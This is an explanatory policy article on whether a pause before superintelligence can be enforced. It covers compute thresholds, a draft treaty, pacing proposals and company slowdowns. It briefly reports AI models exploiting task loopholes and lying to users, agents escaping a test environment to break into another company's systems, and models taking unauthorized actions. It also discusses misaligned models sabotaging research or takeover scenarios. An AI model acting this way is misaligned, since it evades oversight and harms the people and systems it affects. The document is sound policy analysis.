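# Can a pause before superintelligence be enforced in time, and what follows if control is lost?

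## What a pause would have to achieve, and by when

An AI pause, or halt, is a stop to work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable, whether or not it has an end date. Its advocates want one in place before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They mainly fear loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 independent experts, judged that the systems of late 2025 were not capable enough to cause this but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

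The demand for a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium (Fortune, 2023). The leading laboratories did not pause, but in July 2026 their employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

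A pause before superintelligence would have to start in time and last long enough. The deadline and the required length both depend on how companies build AI systems.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Instead of writing the weights themselves, developers run a program that feeds the network text, images or audio, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, over billions or trillions of examples. Because the model's behavior comes from this process rather than from lines of code, nobody can give it a particular goal by editing its weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature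 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as one of their reasons for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Pre-training is the heaviest part of the work. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Much recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models reason at length before they answer. A company may release the finished model to customers or keep it for its own staff. Outsiders see little of this internal use, where a new model can begin to help build the next one.

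The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. At a sustained 40 percent of that rate, 100,000 of these chips would take nearly five months to complete a run of Grok 4's size.

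Companies keep the chips in data centers, and the big ones are hard to overlook. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its capacity is about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Analysts compare sites' computing capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of a single H100. The largest site's capacity rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that it doubles every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion. This growth makes a fixed limit easier to exceed over time. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, and by December 2025 a single Microsoft site could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month,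 as Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

### Why rules count computation

A regulator could in principle hold back AI by restricting any of its three technical inputs: data, algorithms or computation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why computation is the easiest to govern. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models without taking them from their owner, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell or rent out. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one powerful cluster, which makes the runs detectable. The number and speed of chips are easy to measure and report, and only a few firms dominate the key steps of making them.

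A pause is meant to keep AI below the capability threshold, the level of ability beyond which people might no longer be able to correct or shut down a system. Nobody knows where that level is, so rules use a compute threshold instead, which is a measurable limit on computation. Scher and colleagues propose to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose these numbers cautiously because the danger level is unknown. The resulting limit is strict enough that the Grok 4 run exceeded it by a factor of about 500.

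Training computation also becomes a less accurate stand-in for ability over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given ability with less computation each year. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount needed falls by a factor of about three a year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with today's methods. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current frontier models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Two other developments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* further weaken the link between computation and ability. Developers can now train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones and spread training over several sites, so many projects depend less on one huge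 data center than they used to. Training on a larger model's outputs helps other developers catch up, though it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

### Who would have to stop

Few organizations work at the frontier. The main users of the largest data centers in Epoch AI's records are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. All are American-owned, and several rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Chinese laboratories are some months behind, and they lack hardware more than ideas. A large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Both groups rely on a supply chain that a handful of firms control, among them Nvidia in the United States for chip design, ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits, and TSMC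 in Taiwan for fabrication.

Having few parties makes an agreement easier to imagine, but they would still have an incentive to break it. A single company could stop tomorrow, but according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that would do little besides change which company leads.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People still take part in this research. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this increase overstates the gain in productivity. The ability to write code on request still falls short of the ability to decide what to investigate, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports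 that many observers stress this gap.

The evidence on judgment is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments, chosen because its researchers had gone off course, and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, to the human's choice in 64 percent of cases. But where the human's move had already been strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Nonetheless, by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates a sharp acceleration to that summer.

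If AI systems do most of the research, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of chips rather than researchers, so the time left for a pause could shrink faster than past trends suggest. Scher and colleagues observe that once a model can automate much of AI development, banning new training runs is not enough, because people can use that model to find more efficient algorithms. Rules would then also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive checks.

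### Halt, pacing and ban

A halt in this sense leaves existing systems running. The 2023 letter explicitly allowed work on them to continue, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep current applications available. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Amodei, who favors pacing, says training would continue, but companies would have enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. One possible tool is a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones.

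Unlike a permanent ban, a halt has conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues say a halt could last decades, but they list what might justify lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Anthropic argues that any credible pause must specify in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Otherwise, parties to the same agreement could disagree about whether the halt was over.

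Any of these arrangements also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. How good verification has to be depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts breaking the rules. The breakout time may be short if chips and data centers stay in place, but Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled them along with the factories that supply them.

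### The two conditions

Let *A* be the time that governments need to reach an agreement and *F* the further time until it is in force with working checks. Let *T* be the time until someone crosses the capability threshold if nothing intervenes. The speed condition is then:

*A* + *F* < *T*

Let *H* be the time for which the halt keeps everyone below the threshold, and *S* the time that researchers still need, when the halt begins, to learn to build such systems safely. The duration condition is:

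*H* ≥ *S*

All of these quantities are hard to estimate. *F* may end long after a treaty is signed. The arms-control regimes that Anthropic takes as precedents, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, and required trust as much as equipment. *T* can change during negotiations. Pacing would lengthen it, and companies rushing to finish before the rules take effect would shorten it. *H* depends on capability, not law, so the promised halt can fail while the treaty is still in force. A government could therefore at best estimate how likely each condition is to hold.

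A pause can begin in time and still stop working too soon, as this example with invented round numbers shows. The capability threshold is four years away. Governments take two years to agree on a treaty and one more to put it into force, so the halt begins with a year to spare. The treaty caps training runs at a hundredth of the computation needed to cross the threshold with the methods of that time. It does not restrict research into better methods, which cuts the computation needed by a factor of three every year. The saving reaches 81-fold after four years of the halt and passes 100-fold a few months later, when a run within the legal limit can cross the threshold. Safety research needs ten years from the start of the halt, so the halt falls almost six years short.

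If the treaty had also restricted research and slowed the annual gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the same hundredfold margin would have lasted a little over eleven years, longer than the ten years needed for safety. Scher and colleagues want limits on research for this reason, though they concede that such limits are controversial and normally a bad idea. The alternative is to keep lowering the cap as methods improve. Each year, inspectors would then have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's, until the rules eventually covered ordinary consumer computers.

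People disagree perhaps most widely about how long a pause must last. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce it substantially and still not be enough. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is less than even the shorter period Amodei describes. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, they estimated that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Getting from there to superintelligence would take more time, but they don't try to estimate how much.

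## The case for stopping now by treaty

A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger every country, whoever built it. Advocates of an immediate halt conclude that persuading careful developers to stop is not enough, because a single careless project could still cause the disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, base their case for a treaty on a weaker claim. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and governments already act against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. The 10 percent figure only sums up opinions, but even a 1 percent risk would be tens of times greater than some that regulators refuse to accept.

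No one knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to find out in time, and cite easier problems that remained unsolved in 2025. Users could still trick the best models into producing material that developers had tried to block. Models also exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users.

If nobody can control a superintelligence, no government gains by having one. Andrea Miotti, founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, makes this argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, also makes it in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition of states. This shared interest helps only if governments believe in the danger,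 and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop.

### Why delay makes a halt harder to enforce

The more AI chips are sold before a treaty takes effect, the more inspectors will have to find. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret state-run AI facilities existed in 2025, but they expect governments to consider building them as the stakes become clear. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, which could reduce the control that a few firms now have over production.

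Better algorithms also make projects harder to detect, because they reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today will need fewer than 100 in a little over four years.

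Enforcement would suffer most if someone trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, because inspectors would then have to know what people were doing with every copy. Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop well before anyone trains such a dangerous model.

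*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an alarming but survivable incident that would finally move them to act. ControlAI thinks the world has already had warnings, and *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) recounts one from August. OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for making such assessments. A warning may also come too late to be useful if the incident involves a model that already exists and that others can copy.

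Waiting would help enforcement in one respect. Engineers are working on chips that could report their own use and resist tampering, which would let inspectors monitor them remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state. They would rather start with on-site inspectors and add the technology when it is ready.

### The draft agreement

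In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty with fifteen articles, most with notes on historical precedent. In Article I, the parties promise not to engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

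Article III sets up the coalition, which any state may join. An Executive Council governs it, and the council's first members are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. With so few members the council could act quickly, but each member can veto any new measure. As written, a member could even veto surprise inspections of its own sites, although both countries would also gather their own intelligence.

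Article IV sets limits on training. The table lists each limit and how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach it at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed. An owner could keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, any training run | Advance approval and monitoring | About 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Ban, aimed at models that predate the treaty | About 73 days |
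| 10²⁴ FLOP, any training run | Ban | About 2 years |

Before starting a run in the monitored band, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs large enough to be banned.

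The upper limit would have ruled out training some of the freely downloadable models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have, because it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could recall the ones whose weights were public. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models. It looks like the weakest of the three limits, because the owner of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could exceed it in under three months. The technical body could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility.

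Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

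Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would refuse to sell to outsiders by default, which would give states a reason to join. Article VII would let inspectors check how the chips are used. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

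Articles IX to XII cover checks on researchers, inspections, disputes and, as a last resort, force against violators. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds are still low enough, and Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years. The treaty has no end date. A country may leave under Article XV with twelve months' notice, but before leaving it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for exit terms this strict. They also note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

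### Why the draft restricts research

The most contentious part of the treaty is Article VIII, which covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites
- better ways of fabricating AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would class each project as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

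Without such limits, better methods would gradually undo the cap on computation. Steady progress would at least be noticeable, but a sudden invention on the scale of the transformer might weaken the cap without warning. Scher and colleagues expect there is room for more such inventions, since current models need far more data to learn than a person does. Someone might also find an approach to AI that barely needs specialized chips, in which case inspectors in data centers would be looking in the wrong places. The restrictions on hardware have a similar purpose, since a more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity, which makes a secret data center harder to notice.

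Governments have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private industry, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI knowledge is much more widespread, and millions of people know the basics. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only some hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, so governments could keep track of many of them. A few researchers with ordinary computers could still pursue an alternative approach, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be harder to notice.

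### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that advances in AI could make it less effective, and this may already have happened. The draft focuses on training because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up AI research much. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has since begun, a treaty signed now would need to include closer supervision of existing models, which the draft was meant to make unnecessary.

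The other reservation is that the political will did not exist, though there has been some movement since. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but said the urgency required practical solutions. But support for talks or pacing falls well short of support for a halt that could last decades.

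Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path that could begin before there is the political will for a treaty. The first stage includes a joint American and Chinese declaration and a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later the two countries would notify each other of large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The treaty comes only in the fourth stage. Arms-control agreements have often grown this way, but a slow build-up is hard to reconcile with the argument that enforcement gets harder over time.

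Even a successful treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list the forgone benefits of more capable AI, the loss of the American technological lead, the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets. They also concede that a state could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison depends on superintelligence being near. If it is far off, the public would be exposed to the harms of surveillance while avoiding little danger.

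### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty. Lifland (2026) wrote on December 1, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal, which could be the group's own Plan A or a stricter Plan S, for which Lifland cites the draft by Scher and colleagues. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Under this fallback, Plan B, the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

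The AI Futures Project described Plan A in July 2026 in a long scenario, *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; the group would otherwise have expected it in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was worth recommending what would be good even to people who would probably not listen.

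Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can audit. Companies may then train more capable models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. They keep these systems in heavily secured data centers and use them to work on alignment and other problems. Superintelligence follows once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned.

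The economy would still change quickly under this "slowdown." Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The plans therefore differ on whether people can safely use AI more capable than today's to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate its own development. They allow that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones might be misaligned. Plan A accepts some of this risk and relies on confinement to get useful work from systems that may not be fully trustworthy. Alexander admits that the same methods would not contain a superintelligence.

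Alexander accepts the risk partly because he expects a treaty to decay, as several arms-control agreements have, and a rival to make progress with the chips it has hidden. A fifty-year halt that achieved nothing could end with the race resuming. Scher and colleagues also recognize that their agreement might fail, but they would prepare for a long halt because governments can shorten it later if alignment proves easier than they fear.

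The two plans take nearly opposite approaches to research. The draft treaty forbids sharing the most dangerous findings, while Plan A makes all AI research public so that outsiders can check the companies' work and dozens of firms can reach the frontier. Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, but one reader objected that this would fail as long as researchers could publish their discoveries. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to stricter limits if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. It also said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

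Pausing first would put the negotiators under pressure, because the American lead over China, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months, would shrink while they talked. Plan B has the same limit, because a country determined not to lose can only slow down by about as much as it leads. To gain more time, it would also have to hold China back.

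## The case for slowing down without stopping

Supporters of pacing also fear that companies will build AI systems they cannot control, but they consider a full stop unachievable. No company wants to stop while its rivals continue, and a halt would delay the benefits of better AI, in medicine for instance. They argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to make them safe, so governments and companies should first build the means to slow the growth of capability, and then slow it.

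Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues that at any given time people can safely develop AI only within a certain range of capability. Safety research extends that range, and developers use risk evaluation to find its limit. Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back development when going further would exceed the range. Without that ability, people are safe only as long as safety research keeps up with AI capabilities.

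### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In their statement of July 28, 2026, the AI employees asked the US government only to back international work on the tools, both technical and institutional, that people would need to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

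Mowshowitz reproduced their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capability might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped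 shape the wording.

The request was modest enough for people with different views to sign it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Others may have signed in the hope that nobody would ever need the tools. The signatures are good evidence that many people working on frontier AI think the tools are missing, but little evidence of how much AI development should slow down.

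### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must slow down. He had seen little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do misbehave in revealing ways, so Amodei thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time.

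Two developments had changed his mind. One was the acceleration since the summer, which he attributes to recursive self-improvement. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar acceleration at his own company, Anthropic. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

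The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

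His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.
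- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and has begun working with them. A White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the domestic part of the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

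- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release.
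- **Embedded evaluators.** The law extends Anthropic's voluntary commitment to every frontier company.
- **A speed limit.** Companies may not proceed to full recursive self-improvement, without human involvement.
- **Pacing.** The government moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he criticizes much else.

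One way the law could apply the pacing principle, according to Amodei, is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If safety research stalled, such a rule would keep capabilities from advancing. This is close to a conditional halt, but development continues by default and each company can earn permission to go on. A halt under the treaty by Scher and colleagues would last until the whole field had shown that it could build superintelligence safely.

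### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American halt that China ignores. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that binds China and that inspectors can verify, so its strength depends on whether such a treaty is possible. The benefits of AI are a reason to avoid any delay that does not improve safety. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt would lead to many more such deaths. Slowing down would also delay cures, though by less than a long halt.

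Most of the disagreement is about whether people can build advanced AI safely. Amodei says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the remaining risk very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. An extra year of careful work is worth a great deal if Amodei is right, but it may change little if alignment needs discoveries that nobody knows how to make.

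Amodei hopes Anthropic can start a "race to the top," in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### How the instruments work

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 in response to the employees' statement, gives the most detailed list of policy tools. The group worked on it for about a week and calls its proposals tentative. The group thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

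During a waiting period, a company could not use a new model for AI research, but it could still test the model, study it and perhaps sell it. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could increase it substantially. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

The nine-month wait gives people time to discover a model's faults before it can influence its successor. A misaligned model that helps with research could sabotage the work, or train the next model to share its aims. The rule also lets the public encounter a new model before it starts speeding up research, whereas companies now tend to use their best systems in private. The faster AI is improving, the more the rule slows research, because researchers have to work with an older model. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement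 will be rapid therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would probably want to exempt safety testing, but any exemption could become a loophole. Amodei's version also applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might advance in steps small enough to avoid it.

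**Shares of computation.** A government could instead limit the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes that they use at least 70 percent of their computation to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would then have 5,000 left for training more capable models and running the related experiments. It could still earn money from the 70,000 serving customers.

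Auditors would check that the customers were real. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise they could have a customer do part of their research and send back the results.

The safety share is harder to enforce, since much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and nearly all the code, so a company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would be paying for work that benefited its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement was working.

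The same measure can produce a complete pause. If companies had to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, they could not train frontier models. The AI Futures Project recommends this requirement as a stopgap while governments prepare more precise controls.

A fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total capacity doubled every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data center has, then after about two and a half years 5 percent of it would equal the company's entire capacity today. Regulators would have to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, as the AI Futures Project proposes. In the group's modeling, limits on computation slow progress more at lower levels of capability, while the nine-month rule has more effect at higher levels, where extra time is most valuable.

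The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed. Unlike a simple speed limit, this would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs and for withdrawing a model they had caught misbehaving.

The AI Futures Project's worked example caps the risk of an AI takeover at about 1 percent per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the total would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose such a high cap because, in the example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of takeover, and 40 percent is as low as the United States can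 get while staying ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain, but a great deal of danger could remain even if a pacing policy worked as intended. The system would also depend on the judgment of the assessors. Companies would press them for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

**Embedded evaluators.** All of these rules need evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. They would verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. The AI Futures Project thinks such auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for rules within one country. An agreement between countries would need stronger technical checks,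 because a government can tamper with hardware and supply chains in ways a company probably would not.

### What companies have done voluntarily

The first slowdowns followed accidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during tests, as Nolan (2026) reported in September. Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

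In November, Anthropic slowed down without a new accident prompting it. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its weight security and alignment, and it may extend the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

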